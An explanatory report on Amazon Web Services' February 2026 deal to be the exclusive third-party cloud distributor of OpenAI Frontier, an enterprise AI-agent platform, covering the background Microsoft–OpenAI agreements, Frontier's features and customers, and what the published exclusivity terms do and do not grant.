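# AWS as the exclusive third-party cloud distributor of OpenAI Frontier

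## Cloud providers, OpenAI and the agreements in force before February 2026

OpenAI Frontier is a platform for building, deploying and managing teams of AI agents, systems that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, launched it for companies on 5 February 2026. On 27 February Amazon announced that its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), would be the "exclusive third-party cloud distribution provider" for Frontier, and that Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft, OpenAI's longest-standing large investor, already held its own exclusive rights over the sale of OpenAI's models through its cloud, Azure. By mid-March Microsoft was considering legal action, according to a Financial Times story relayed in Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026). On 27 April Microsoft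 and OpenAI amended their agreement.

None of the three companies has published the contracts. Outsiders know the terms from press reports and from the companies' short announcements, which each company wrote with investors and customers in mind.

### What a cloud provider sells

A cloud provider owns data centres full of computers and rents out their use over the internet. AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest, and Oracle runs a smaller one. In the most basic arrangement, a customer rents processors and storage, runs its own software on them and pays for what it uses. Providers also sell finished services, such as databases, that spare the customer the work of running the software. Amazon Bedrock is one such service for AI models. It lets a customer use models from several makers, including Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Cohere and Amazon itself, under one account and one set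 of controls (Amazon, 2026). Each big provider also runs a cloud marketplace, a shop for other companies' software, where purchases go on the customer's cloud bill.

OpenAI can therefore deal with a cloud provider as a customer that rents its machines, as a supplier whose products it resells, or both. Much of the argument over Frontier depends on the difference between hosting, which means running the software on a given company's machines, and distribution, which means selling it to customers. Different companies can do each, so a customer could in principle buy a program through AWS that runs entirely on Azure.

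Most customers never handle an AI model directly, because a leading model needs racks of specialised chips to run and its maker usually keeps the weights (the billions of numbers that make up the trained model) secret. They use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Developers use OpenAI's API to build its models into their own applications, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) explains. Each request to a model is called a model call. For example, an airline's software might send the text of a complaint with an instruction to sort it by urgency. The model runs on that text, a step engineers call inference, and returns an answer. The airline typically pays by the amount of text sent and received.

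An agent links many model calls to complete a task. Suppose the airline wants the complaint settled and not just sorted. The software around the model sends the complaint, and the model outputs a request to look up the booking. The software looks it up and sends the result back in another call. The model's next output is a proposed refund, and the calls continue until the refund has been paid and a letter sent. OpenAI (2026) similarly describes agents as keeping context, working through several steps, using tools and taking action in business systems. The software around the model also has to store what the agent has done so far, limit what it can access and log its actions, and companies now sell that software as a separate product.

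### Why large companies buy through the cloud they already use

Large companies often commit to spending a minimum amount with a cloud provider over several years in exchange for a discount. This committed spend affects the cost of later purchases. Suppose a retailer has promised AWS $30 million over three years, is on course to use only $25 million, and must pay the difference regardless. Buying $5 million of AI directly from OpenAI would add $5 million to its total spending, while buying it through AWS would add nothing if the purchase counted toward the commitment.

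When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went on general sale on Bedrock in June 2026, it cost the same there as from OpenAI, and spending on it counted toward existing AWS commitments, according to AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026). For software in the marketplace, OpenAI promises only that "eligible" spending will count, in *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace*, so a buyer has to check its own contract.

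A bank that takes on a new supplier has to vet how that supplier stores data, who can see it and what happens after a breach, which can take months. A service inside the bank's existing cloud comes under rules its staff have already approved. Amazon makes this a large part of its pitch for OpenAI's models on Bedrock, saying that the customer's existing permissions, private network connections, encryption and activity logs all apply to them, with "no new security model to learn". The charges also appear on the same invoice as the customer's other AWS services.

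Nearly all of this testimony comes from people with a commercial interest. Colleen Kapase, OpenAI's vice president for partnerships, told Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy*, that the cloud providers bring "committed customers with large budgets". Shub Bhowmick, whose engineering firm Tredence is an OpenAI partner, argued in the same article that models will reach companies through the clouds because companies have built their systems there. Neither estimated how many buyers OpenAI would have missed without the clouds. OpenAI's conduct is better evidence, because it opened offers on the AWS, Google Cloud and Oracle marketplaces in 2026 alone, even though it already sold directly to businesses.

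### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to October 2025

Microsoft's investment began with $1 billion in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) gave the cost of computing as the reason. Greg Brockman, one of the founders, wrote that building a product was the most obvious way to cover this cost, but would have meant a change of focus. OpenAI instead planned to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising it. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI announced the exclusivity at the outset, although SiliconANGLE's brief history dates it four years later. The stated aim of the partnership was artificial general intelligence (AGI). Brockman described AGI as a system able to master a field to world-expert level, and to master more fields than any one person. The companies later tied several contract terms to the arrival of AGI.

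Microsoft invested more in OpenAI in 2021 and again in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI (2023) confirmed that Azure would remain the exclusive cloud for all its workloads "across our research, API and products". By then, Microsoft (2023) was also offering developers direct access to OpenAI's models through the Azure OpenAI Service and using the models in its own products, such as GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Businesses could buy API access to the models from either OpenAI or Microsoft, and in both cases the models ran on Azure.

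The first large loosening of Microsoft's exclusivity came on 21 January 2025, together with Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building data centres with other partners. Microsoft replaced its exclusive claim on new computing capacity with a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI then had to use Azure unless Microsoft could not supply what it needed (Neowin, *Microsoft and OpenAI announce key change to their multi-year partnership*). Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build extra capacity, mainly for research and training models.

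Microsoft made no concessions on sales. The OpenAI API stayed exclusive to Azure, Microsoft kept its rights to use OpenAI's intellectual property in its own products, and the two companies continued to share revenue in both directions. SiliconANGLE, citing CNBC, put Microsoft's share at 20% of OpenAI's sales of products such as ChatGPT subscriptions.

OpenAI soon used its new freedom to buy from other cloud providers. In the summer of 2025 it agreed to run services on Google's cloud, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft should have had the right of first refusal on that work under the January terms, so it presumably declined. OpenAI had also taken on Oracle as a supplier.

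On 28 October 2025 the two companies announced a new agreement, which was still in force when Amazon's deal arrived four months later. OpenAI was turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and it needed Microsoft's support. OpenAI (2025) set out the terms:

- Microsoft held about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.
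- OpenAI committed itself to buying a further $250 billion of Azure services.
- Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing.
- Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032, and would cover models built after AGI.
- Azure API exclusivity, Microsoft's right to be the only cloud provider of OpenAI's API, would last until AGI.

The stake implies that OpenAI as a whole is worth about $500 billion. Microsoft had invested $13.8 billion, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft secures 27% stake in OpenAI in new deal*, so its holding was worth nearly ten times what it had paid. Its share had been 32.5% before OpenAI's recent funding rounds, which suggests that the share fell because new investors diluted it, not because Microsoft sold. GeekWire read the $250 billion and the right of first refusal as a trade in which Microsoft got certainty about future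 Azure revenue and OpenAI got the freedom to buy computing elsewhere.

The new AGI terms also gave Microsoft some protection. Under the older contract, OpenAI's board alone could declare that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft then risked losing access to later models, according to Ticong (2025) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. From October, an independent expert panel had to verify any such declaration. OpenAI could now develop some products with other companies and offer the non-API ones on any cloud.

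OpenAI could now rent computing from anyone, but a rival cloud still could not offer the API to OpenAI's proprietary models. The one exception let OpenAI serve US national security customers on any cloud. Ticong's conclusion that the two companies were "no longer bound by exclusivity" was therefore right about computing but wrong about sales.

### The $38 billion contract with AWS

Six days later, on 3 November, OpenAI (2025) announced that it had committed $38 billion over seven years to rent computing from AWS. It would get hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's AI chips, in clusters suited to both training new models and answering ChatGPT's users. OpenAI began using the capacity at once, and the companies aimed to have all of it in place before the end of 2026. The commitment was less than a sixth of what OpenAI had just promised Azure.

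OpenAI was only a customer in this arrangement. ChatGPT could run on Amazon's machines, but neither company has disclosed any right for Amazon to sell ChatGPT or the models behind it. The only OpenAI models then on Bedrock were open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI said they had thousands of customers there, including Peloton and Thomson Reuters. Its leading proprietary models were absent, which is consistent with Azure's API exclusivity at the time. When OpenAI's frontier (most capable) models came to Bedrock in April 2026, Amazon called this the "first time" that AWS customers could reach them through the services they already used.

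Amazon was supplying computers for OpenAI's products, but AWS customers who wanted OpenAI's best models had to buy them from OpenAI directly or from Microsoft, Amazon's chief rival in the cloud. When the February 2026 deal was announced, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said many developers and companies were eager to run services built on OpenAI's models on AWS.

### Dates, October 2025 to December 2026

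- **28 October 2025:** OpenAI and Microsoft announced their new agreement.
- **3 November 2025:** OpenAI and AWS announced the $38 billion computing contract.
- **5 February 2026:** OpenAI launched Frontier.
- **27 February 2026:** Amazon and OpenAI announced the Frontier distribution deal, the $50 billion investment and a $100 billion enlargement of the computing contract over eight years.
- **27 February 2026:** OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that the day's announcements left their October terms unchanged.
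- **18 March 2026:** Reuters relayed the Financial Times report that Microsoft was considering legal action.
- **27 April 2026:** Microsoft and OpenAI announced an amended agreement.
- **28 April 2026:** OpenAI and AWS opened limited previews of OpenAI's models, its coding agent Codex and Bedrock Managed Agents, a service for running agents.
- **1 June 2026:** AWS made GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex generally available on Bedrock.
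- **9 July 2026:** Amazon added the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna.
- **11 August 2026:** Amazon offered two OpenAI cybersecurity models to eligible customers.
- **8 September 2026:** Amazon made GPT-6 Astra generally available on Bedrock.
- **21 October 2026:** OpenAI and Google Cloud announced that OpenAI's models were coming to Google Cloud.
- **9 November 2026:** OpenAI put ChatGPT Enterprise on sale in AWS Marketplace.
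- **1 December 2026:** OpenAI announced further cybersecurity models on Bedrock and credits for eligible AWS customers, with Bedrock Managed Agents in public preview.

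## What OpenAI Frontier is and how it differs from OpenAI's models

OpenAI Frontier is software for running a company's AI agents. It connects them to the company's data, gives them a place to work, measures their results and limits what they can access. Frontier is the software around an agent's model calls, not a model itself. OpenAI calls the agents "AI coworkers" and compares setting them up to hiring, since a new employee also needs to learn the business and get tools, feedback and access to the right systems.

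At launch Frontier was also partly a consulting service. It was not yet a generally available packaged product, according to an OpenAI spokesperson interviewed for TechTarget's *OpenAI Frontier AI agent platform targets enterprises*. It bundled existing OpenAI products, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, with two toolkits for building agents, the Agents SDK and AgentKit. OpenAI's "forward-deployed engineers", who work inside the customer's organisation, would connect these to the customer's systems. The spokesperson expected much of that work to be bespoke, so two companies that bought Frontier in early 2026 may have ended up with rather different systems. That makes it harder to say exactly what AWS would be distributing.

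### The four parts of the platform

OpenAI's launch post describes an unnamed customer that tests hardware. Millions of its tests had failed, and its engineers were spending nearly half their time looking for the causes in logs, documents and code. OpenAI says agents cut the time to find the cause of a failure from about four hours to a few minutes.

An agent investigating a failed test needs the simulation logs, the internal documents and the code, which a large company often keeps in separate systems. Business Context, the first part of Frontier, connects a company's data warehouses (central stores of records), customer records, ticketing tools and internal applications. OpenAI calls the result a "semantic layer", a shared account of what the company's data refer to. An agent could use it to recognise that a part number in a test log and a product name in a support ticket refer to the same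 device. The data stay where they are, and Frontier reaches them through open standards. The only standard TechTarget could identify at launch was the Model Context Protocol, a common way of linking agents to tools and data.

The second part, Agent Execution, is the environment in which agents work with files, run code and use tools. Here the hardware customer's agents would read the logs, trace the fault through the code and produce a likely cause and a next step. Several agents can work in parallel. They also store memories of past work, so an agent that has traced one failure to a bad sensor could use that memory when a similar failure appears.

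The third part is evaluation and optimisation. Managers can track agents' success rates, accuracy and response speed on dashboards, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches centralized agent platform*. OpenAI does not describe how the hardware customer graded its agents. An obvious method would be to compare each diagnosis with the cause an engineer later confirmed. OpenAI says agents improve through this feedback, but does not explain in its launch post how a poor score changes what an agent does next.

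The last part covers identity, permissions and limits. Each agent has its own identity, like an employee's login, and the company decides what that identity can access. The debugging agent might be allowed to read test logs and code but not to change the code or open payroll files. According to OpenAI's product page for Frontier, one access system covers both employees and agents, and detailed logs record what the agents do. The company could therefore trace a harmful action to a specific agent and the access it used.

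The four-hour figure is OpenAI's own, and OpenAI does not say how it measured the time or how often the agents found the right cause. OpenAI also puts the engineers' work at "thousands of hours" a year, but investigating a million failures at four hours each would take four million hours. Either the engineers investigated only a small fraction of the failures, or one investigation often explained many of them. The saving could still be real. But OpenAI published the result on the day it launched Frontier, among lessons from years of work with large companies, so it probably came from a pilot or custom project rather than the platform later customers received.

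### Where agents run, and whose agents they can be

Agents on Frontier can run on local machines, in the customer's own cloud or on machines that OpenAI hosts. A bank that keeps its data on AWS could run its agents there too. VentureBeat reports that customers can also choose where to store their data.

An agent can run in a different place from the model it uses. An agent on the bank's AWS servers must send each model call to wherever the model runs, and OpenAI did not say in its launch post where that would be. This omission matters for the dispute with Microsoft because the October 2025 agreement treated OpenAI's API differently from its other products.

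A company can use OpenAI's agents on Frontier or bring agents that it built itself or bought from another supplier. Employees can reach them through ChatGPT, OpenAI's web browser Atlas or the business software they already use. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told reporters that the platform would support agents from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Launches Frontier, a New Platform to Deploy AI Agents Inside Enterprises*. Simo called Frontier "a recognition that we're not going to build everything ourselves".

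Other software companies have reason to be wary of this offer. *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises to power apps* (Goldman, 2026) points out that Salesforce and Microsoft want customers to use agents embedded in their own products, which already hold the customer's data. Frontier sits on top of all those products. If its agents could handle a sales process without anyone logging into Salesforce, the customer might stop paying for so many Salesforce accounts. Simo replied that Frontier could help software companies by giving them a way to reach large customers. Both could be true, but Microsoft was in an awkward position either way, because it was a large shareholder in OpenAI and also sold a rival to the product that Amazon was about to distribute.

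### Frontier, frontier models and OpenAI's other products

The name Frontier can be confusing because OpenAI has used "frontier models" for the most capable AI systems since 2023, as The Biggish's *OpenAI launches Frontier agent platform, name clashes with own model terminology* noted in the week of the launch. GPT-6 Astra is a frontier model, but a developer can use it without buying Frontier, and a company could use Frontier to manage an agent that runs on an Anthropic model.

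In running text, a capital letter distinguishes the Frontier platform from frontier models, but many headlines capitalise every word. "OpenAI Frontier Models Come to AWS" would be an accurate headline for April 2026, when OpenAI's leading models reached Amazon Bedrock, but a reader who remembered the February announcement could easily take it to mean that AWS had begun selling the Frontier platform. Two real headlines in OpenAI's *Product News and Updates* from November 2026 could cause similar confusion, although they don't contain the word "Frontier" and are about other products: "ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace" and "Daybreak Red is now available in AWS GovCloud (US-East)".

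OpenAI also adds to the confusion. In November its page for business customers advertised "Frontier models built for the work your teams do every day", where "Frontier" was capitalized only because it began the sentence, and promoted an event called "Cyber at the Frontier". In the trade press, *HP expands OpenAI partnership to scale AI across business* (Mitchell, 2026) described Frontier as the name of HP's partnership with OpenAI, when it is the name of the platform HP is using.

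Frontier also overlaps with several other OpenAI products. Developers who use the OpenAI API have traditionally had to write the software around an agent themselves. OpenAI partly changed this on 10 September 2026 by releasing the Agents API, which runs cloud agents for developers. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) explains that the service manages an agent's context, tools and long sessions using the same underlying software as Codex. Frontier's execution layer does much of the same work. However, the Agents API is for developers building a particular application, while Frontier is meant to govern all of a company's agents, whoever made them.

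ChatGPT Enterprise, launched in 2023, is the business version of the chatbot. Goldman writes that OpenAI pitched it as a way to help employees, whereas Frontier's agents are meant more to carry out whole processes with little human help. OpenAI included ChatGPT Enterprise in the Frontier bundle, so a Frontier customer may well have both. Buying ChatGPT Enterprise in AWS Marketplace does not include Frontier.

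ChatGPT Work makes this distinction even less clear. OpenAI launched it on 9 July 2026 as a mode inside ChatGPT that can act across a user's files and applications, sometimes for hours. *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Work, an agentic tool for automating business workflows* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the tool splits a large goal into smaller tasks and asks for approval before sensitive actions. It uses Codex and the GPT-5.6 models. An employee might use it to turn a folder of sales figures into a presentation, while Frontier is for employers who want to know how many such agents are running and what each can access.

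Presence is the product hardest to tell apart from Frontier. OpenAI (2026) introduced it on 22 July for customer support, outbound sales and some internal work. In its help pages, OpenAI calls Presence a "managed enterprise platform" for building, deploying, operating and improving agents, which is close to its definition of Frontier. Presence also has permissions, evaluations and engineers who install it. Its scope is narrower, because each deployment starts with a specific job, such as resolving billing problems, and for now the agents work only by voice or chat. OpenAI says Presence resolves 75% of incoming issues on its own English-language support line without human help.

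OpenAI did not mention Frontier when it announced Presence, and it has not made clear whether one runs on the other. The Spanish bank BBVA piloted Frontier's approach and later became a design partner for Presence. If the two are separate products, a right to distribute Frontier would not automatically cover Presence.

### Customers and the people who install it

OpenAI named six first adopters in February 2026: HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber. It said that dozens of other existing customers, including BBVA, Cisco and T-Mobile, had "piloted Frontier's approach". Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* overstated this by reporting that dozens of companies had "already adopted Frontier". A company could have tried the approach with OpenAI's engineers and older tools before Frontier was available. In April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser,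 named only Oracle, State Farm and Uber as examples of Frontier customers in *The next phase of enterprise AI* (Dresser, 2026). She had an incentive to give a longer list if one was ready, but the short selection does not prove that the others had left.

The most detailed public case of a company using Frontier is that of HP, the computer maker. HP began testing Frontier in February, and on 28 June OpenAI (2026) announced that HP would expand its use across the company. More than 80% of HP's business goes through partners such as resellers, and over 100,000 of them use its online portal. HP plans to have agents answer partners' questions and handle routine tasks. It is also exploring whether agents on Frontier can use data from the computers it manages for customers to investigate crashes and Wi-Fi faults.

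The impressive results in OpenAI's account come mostly from products other than Frontier. One HP engineer used OpenAI's models to work through 122 proposed code changes in 43 projects within weeks. In a day, a security team fixed several bugs that it thought could have taken up to a month. HP's teams also used ChatGPT to fix security weaknesses and speed up analysis, saving an estimated 82 hours a week. A company could have done all of this with OpenAI's models, ChatGPT and Codex alone. Frontier's job at HP is to track which agents are running, what information they can use and how well they perform. OpenAI gives no figures for that and describes many of Frontier's benefits in the future tense.

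Installing Frontier takes a lot of people. On 23 February, four days before the Amazon announcement, OpenAI began a programme called Frontier Alliances with four consulting firms. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), Boston Consulting Group and McKinsey will help executives decide where to use agents and how to reorganise work around them. Accenture and Capgemini will also connect Frontier to the customer's data and software. According to Kahn's *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini to push its Frontier* (2026), the firms will help sell the platform as well as install it. AWS is therefore not the only outside company bringing Frontier to customers. Kahn expects some tension, because the consultancies also earn money installing the business software that Frontier might displace.

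The Frontier Partners are a separate group of young AI companies that build agents or applications to work with the platform. They include Harvey, Sierra, Decagon, Abridge, Ambience and Clay.

In May OpenAI set up the OpenAI Deployment Company, a business it majority-owns, to put engineers inside customers' organisations. OpenAI (2026) said the new company would start with more than $4 billion of investment and gain about 150 engineers and deployment specialists by acquiring Tomoro, a consulting firm. McKinsey and Capgemini are among the investors. OpenAI now assigns the Deployment Company's engineers to Frontier customers, according to its product page.

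It is less certain whether large companies will trust OpenAI with this work. Mark Beccue, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told TechTarget that competitors already had the account managers, contracts and relationships that take years to build. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company had been expanding its business sales force for some time and had sold more than six million ChatGPT Enterprise seats. Those sales show that OpenAI can sell to companies, but a chatbot subscription requires much less trust than a system that can act on customer records. AWS has many of the relationships Beccue described, which may be part of what OpenAI wanted from the Amazon deal.

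### Availability and price at the end of 2026

In February OpenAI said that Frontier was available to "a limited set of customers" and would become more widely available over the next few months. By early December it did not appear to have announced general availability or published a price. OpenAI sets the price of Presence separately for each customer, and it probably does the same for Frontier, since the amount of engineering work must vary greatly between companies.

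There is no sign that OpenAI has renamed Frontier or formally merged it into another product. Its product page was still online under the original name in November. The page refers to the Deployment Company, so OpenAI must have revised it since May. But the products listed on OpenAI's news page that month included ChatGPT and Codex, not Frontier, and none of the product announcements shown there from 21 October to 10 November were about Frontier. This is weak evidence that OpenAI has lost interest, because the list also omitted Presence, another product OpenAI sells through its account teams.

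OpenAI's statements about strategy have become vaguer. In April Dresser described a plan in which Frontier would govern a company's agents and employees would use them in a "superapp". On 24 August Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, listed OpenAI's layers as computing, "frontier models", "a unified platform", consumer and enterprise products, and devices. Evans (2026), in *Has OpenAI Killed Its ‘AI Superapp’?*, noticed that the superapp was missing from this list. The passage Evans quotes does not name Frontier either. The "unified platform" could be Frontier, but Friar said it helps "developers and businesses build faster", which would describe the API at least as well.

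OpenAI most likely still sells Frontier to a fairly small number of large companies, through negotiated deals that include support from engineers. HP's expansion in June and the revised product page both support this. OpenAI has not disclosed how many customers Frontier has or how much they spend.

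## What "exclusive third-party cloud distribution provider" grants

OpenAI had been offering Frontier to a limited set of customers for three weeks when it gave AWS a right to distribute the platform. Amazon and OpenAI announced that right on 27 February 2026, in almost identical press releases, as one of five parts of a larger deal:

- AWS and OpenAI would build a Stateful Runtime Environment on Amazon Bedrock, to keep an agent's memory, tool state and permissions between steps.
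- AWS would be the "exclusive third-party cloud distribution provider" for Frontier.
- OpenAI would use about 2 gigawatts of computing capacity based on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.
- The two companies would develop customised OpenAI models for Amazon's customer-facing applications.
- Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

The companies expected the runtime to launch within a few months but gave no date for selling Frontier through AWS. In the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, praised the runtime, the Trainium commitment and the chance to invest, but did not mention Frontier. This may mean that Amazon cared more about the other parts of the deal.

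The phrase "exclusive third-party cloud distribution provider" comes from a press release, not a contract. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes a "joint collaboration agreement" covering services that use OpenAI's models. That agreement probably contains the right to distribute Frontier, but Amazon did not file it and did not mention Frontier in the body of the report. Outsiders therefore have to interpret the phrase from its ordinary meaning and the companies' other statements.

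### Distribution, hosting, computing power and licences

AWS could sell Frontier without hosting it. Microsoft said on the day of the announcement that Azure would continue to host the platform, according to GeekWire. A customer who bought Frontier through AWS would therefore have used software running in Microsoft's data centres.

| Role | What it involves | Who held it for Frontier on 27 February 2026 |
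|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Selling or supplying Frontier to customers | OpenAI, and AWS as the only outside cloud provider |
| Hosting | Running Frontier's software | Microsoft Azure |
| Supplying computing power | Renting chips and servers to OpenAI | Azure, with AWS due to add Trainium capacity partly for Frontier |
| Holding a licence | Using OpenAI's technology in one's own products | Microsoft, through 2032 |

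Both Microsoft and Amazon appear in the row on computing power. OpenAI and Amazon said the Trainium capacity would support demand for the runtime, Frontier and "other advanced workloads". Azure could still host Frontier under that arrangement, because different parts of such a platform can run in different places. For example, Azure could run the software that stores permissions and logs while Amazon's chips did some of the agents' other work. OpenAI has not said how it meant to divide the load or how much of the 2 gigawatts was for Frontier.

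Amazon's teams can tailor OpenAI's models for Amazon's own applications, to supplement its Nova models. This permission is narrower than Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's models and products across its business, and Amazon does not appear to have received a licence like Microsoft's.

The word "provider" could describe either a reseller or a marketplace operator, and the rest of the announcement is consistent with both. As a reseller, AWS would buy Frontier from OpenAI, set its own price and contract with the customer. In a typical marketplace sale, OpenAI would set the price and contract with the customer, while AWS would send the bill and take a fee.

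### What "third-party" and "exclusive" restrict

The term "third-party" appears to leave OpenAI free to sell Frontier directly, although exclusive rights in some distribution contracts prevent even a product's maker from selling it. A cloud provider that sells Frontier is a third party because it stands between OpenAI and the customer. GeekWire also read the phrase as applying to companies that want Frontier through a cloud provider rather than from OpenAI.

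Microsoft seems to count as a third party, even though it owned roughly a quarter of OpenAI. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the letter that sets out the terms of the later $35 billion investment, excludes OpenAI's investors from its definition of OpenAI's affiliates and names Microsoft as one of those investors. The definition applies only to that letter, but it suggests that Amazon and OpenAI regarded Microsoft as an outside company. It would also be odd if an exclusive right for AWS left AWS's main competitor free to sell the same product.

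"Exclusive" means that OpenAI may not appoint another cloud provider to sell Frontier. It does not restrict where customers keep their data or run their agents. OpenAI had launched Frontier as a platform for companies whose systems were "spread across multiple clouds", and neither company withdrew that description in the Amazon announcement. They would have had good reason to keep it, since Frontier would be far less useful to a large company if it could reach only data held on AWS.

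The exclusivity also seems to bind only OpenAI. The companies disclosed no promise by AWS to favour Frontier over other software for managing agents, and AWS has its own, called Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. AWS could in principle put more effort into selling AgentCore than Frontier.

### Five hard cases

The published wording allows a company to buy Frontier directly from OpenAI, because no third party distributes it in that sale. This is true even if all the company's other computing is on Azure or Google Cloud.

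The position is less clear when a customer buys through a consultancy such as Accenture. If Accenture recommends Frontier and the customer signs a contract with OpenAI, the sale is still direct. But Accenture might instead buy Frontier and resell it as part of its own service. Whether AWS's exclusive right prevents this depends on what "cloud" describes. If it describes the type of company, only other cloud providers are excluded and Accenture may resell. If it describes the method, so that "cloud distribution" means supplying software over the internet, Accenture could be infringing AWS's right. The first reading is more natural, and OpenAI is unlikely to have undercut Accenture and the other Frontier Alliances firms, which it had recruited only four days before the Amazon announcement, but the published wording does not settle the question.

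Suppose a retailer keeps its sales records on Google Cloud and wants Frontier's agents to analyse them. The exclusivity wording allows this. The retailer can buy Frontier from OpenAI or AWS and connect it to the records where they are. It could also run the agents on Google's machines. Google would charge for storage and computing as usual, but would not be selling Frontier.

At least under the February wording, a company cannot have Frontier charged to its Azure bill. Microsoft would be acting as a second third-party cloud distributor, and hosting the software does not give Microsoft the right to sell it. The company could run some of its agents on Azure and pay Microsoft for those machines, but OpenAI or AWS would have to bill it for Frontier. Microsoft's licence might let it build a similar product from OpenAI's technology and sell that on Azure, but no disclosed term allowed it to sell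 Frontier itself.

The hardest case is a software maker whose product is built on Frontier. OpenAI invited such companies to build agents that use the business context a customer has already set up in Frontier. A legal software firm, for example, might make an agent that plugs into the customer's own Frontier account. The customer has already paid OpenAI or AWS for the platform, so the firm is selling only its agent and could presumably do so in Google Cloud's marketplace. If the firm instead paid for Frontier and built it into a product whose users never see it, and Google sold that product, Google would arguably be distributing Frontier as a component. Software contracts often have separate rules for embedded products, and this one may too, but the published wording leaves the question open.

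### Terms the companies did not disclose

The announcement leaves out most of what a lawyer would look for in a distribution agreement:

- **Duration.** The companies called the partnership "multi-year". The added AWS spending runs for eight years, but they have not linked the exclusivity to that period.
- **Territory.** They wrote that customers could use Frontier "at global scale", which describes the product and does not establish where AWS has the sole right to sell it.
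- **Resale margin.** They gave neither the share of each sale that AWS keeps nor who sets the price.
- **Minimum sales.** They did not say whether AWS must sell a certain amount to keep its right.
- **Exceptions.** They listed none, whether for government customers, existing contracts, embedded products or later OpenAI platforms.

The lack of a known sales minimum matters because exclusivity can hurt the company that grants it. If AWS sold little, OpenAI could not turn to Google Cloud instead. Suppliers normally protect themselves by requiring minimum sales or keeping a right to end the exclusivity. OpenAI may well have done so, but it needed less protection than most suppliers because it could sell Frontier itself.

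The margin affects Microsoft as well as Amazon. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue also applied to revenue from partnerships with other cloud providers, so Microsoft could evidently profit when AWS sells Frontier. Suppose AWS sold $100 of Frontier and kept $10, and Microsoft took 20% of the remaining $90. Microsoft would get $18, and OpenAI would be left with $72. The $10 is invented. The 20% is the rate reported for products such as ChatGPT subscriptions, and it may not apply to Frontier in this way.

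### What Amazon gave and what it got

Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion on 31 March 2026 and another $35 billion later, subject to conditions. It would receive preferred shares at the same price in both stages, which works out to about $687.69 each. The funding round totaled $110 billion, including $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia, and valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money.

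In return for the larger deal, OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion on AWS over eight years, an average of $12.5 billion a year, on top of its $38 billion contract from November 2025. For comparison, Amazon reported in its first-quarter 2026 results that the annualised revenue of its entire chip business had just passed $20 billion.

The new commitment includes the 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, measured in electrical power. A large nuclear plant produces about one gigawatt, according to GeekWire. OpenAI would use the current Trainium3 chips and their successor, Trainium4, which Amazon expected to start delivering in 2027. Amazon disclosed in its first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026) that the expanded contract also requires AWS's chips to meet performance obligations, but it did not give the required performance or the penalty for missing it.

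Part of Amazon's money was therefore likely to return to it as payment for computing. *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) describes the investment as trading capital for AI computing demand and cloud growth. That seems right, although the $100 billion is revenue, not profit, because Amazon has to build and power the data centres. Jassy also defended the investment on its own merits, telling CNBC that Amazon expected OpenAI to be "one of the very big winners".

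Neither company put a price on the right to distribute Frontier. That right was part of a package with shares and a computing contract, each worth tens of billions of dollars, so the $50 billion cannot be treated as the price of exclusivity.

### Did the later $35 billion depend on the partnership?

Under the commitment letter, Amazon could buy the remaining shares whenever it liked. It had to buy them if OpenAI listed on a US stock market or reached a certain milestone, which Amazon blacked out in the public copy. Amazon would have had five business days to pay after notice of the milestone. Both sides' obligations would end on 31 December 2028 if Amazon had not invested the full amount by then.

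*Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* (Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes) reported in February that the investment could depend on a stock market listing or on OpenAI reaching AGI. The letter confirms the listing condition. GeekWire doubted the AGI condition because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told CNBC that "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". But Altman was ruling out deals that end with AGI, which doesn't exclude a payment that falls due when OpenAI reaches it, so the hidden milestone could still be AGI.

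GeekWire also found the clause that ties the investment to the commercial partnership. If either company validly ended the joint collaboration agreement, Amazon would no longer owe any unpaid part of the $35 billion. The letter has a condition headed "Commercial Agreements", but Amazon blacked out the condition's full text and the definition of a "Material Breach".

The link to the partnership as a whole is therefore certain, but the link to Frontier is inferred. If OpenAI had let Google Cloud sell Frontier in May 2026, the unpaid billions would have been at risk through the termination clause only if the collaboration agreement included the exclusivity and AWS could end the agreement over a breach of it. Both conditions are plausible, but the public documents confirm neither.

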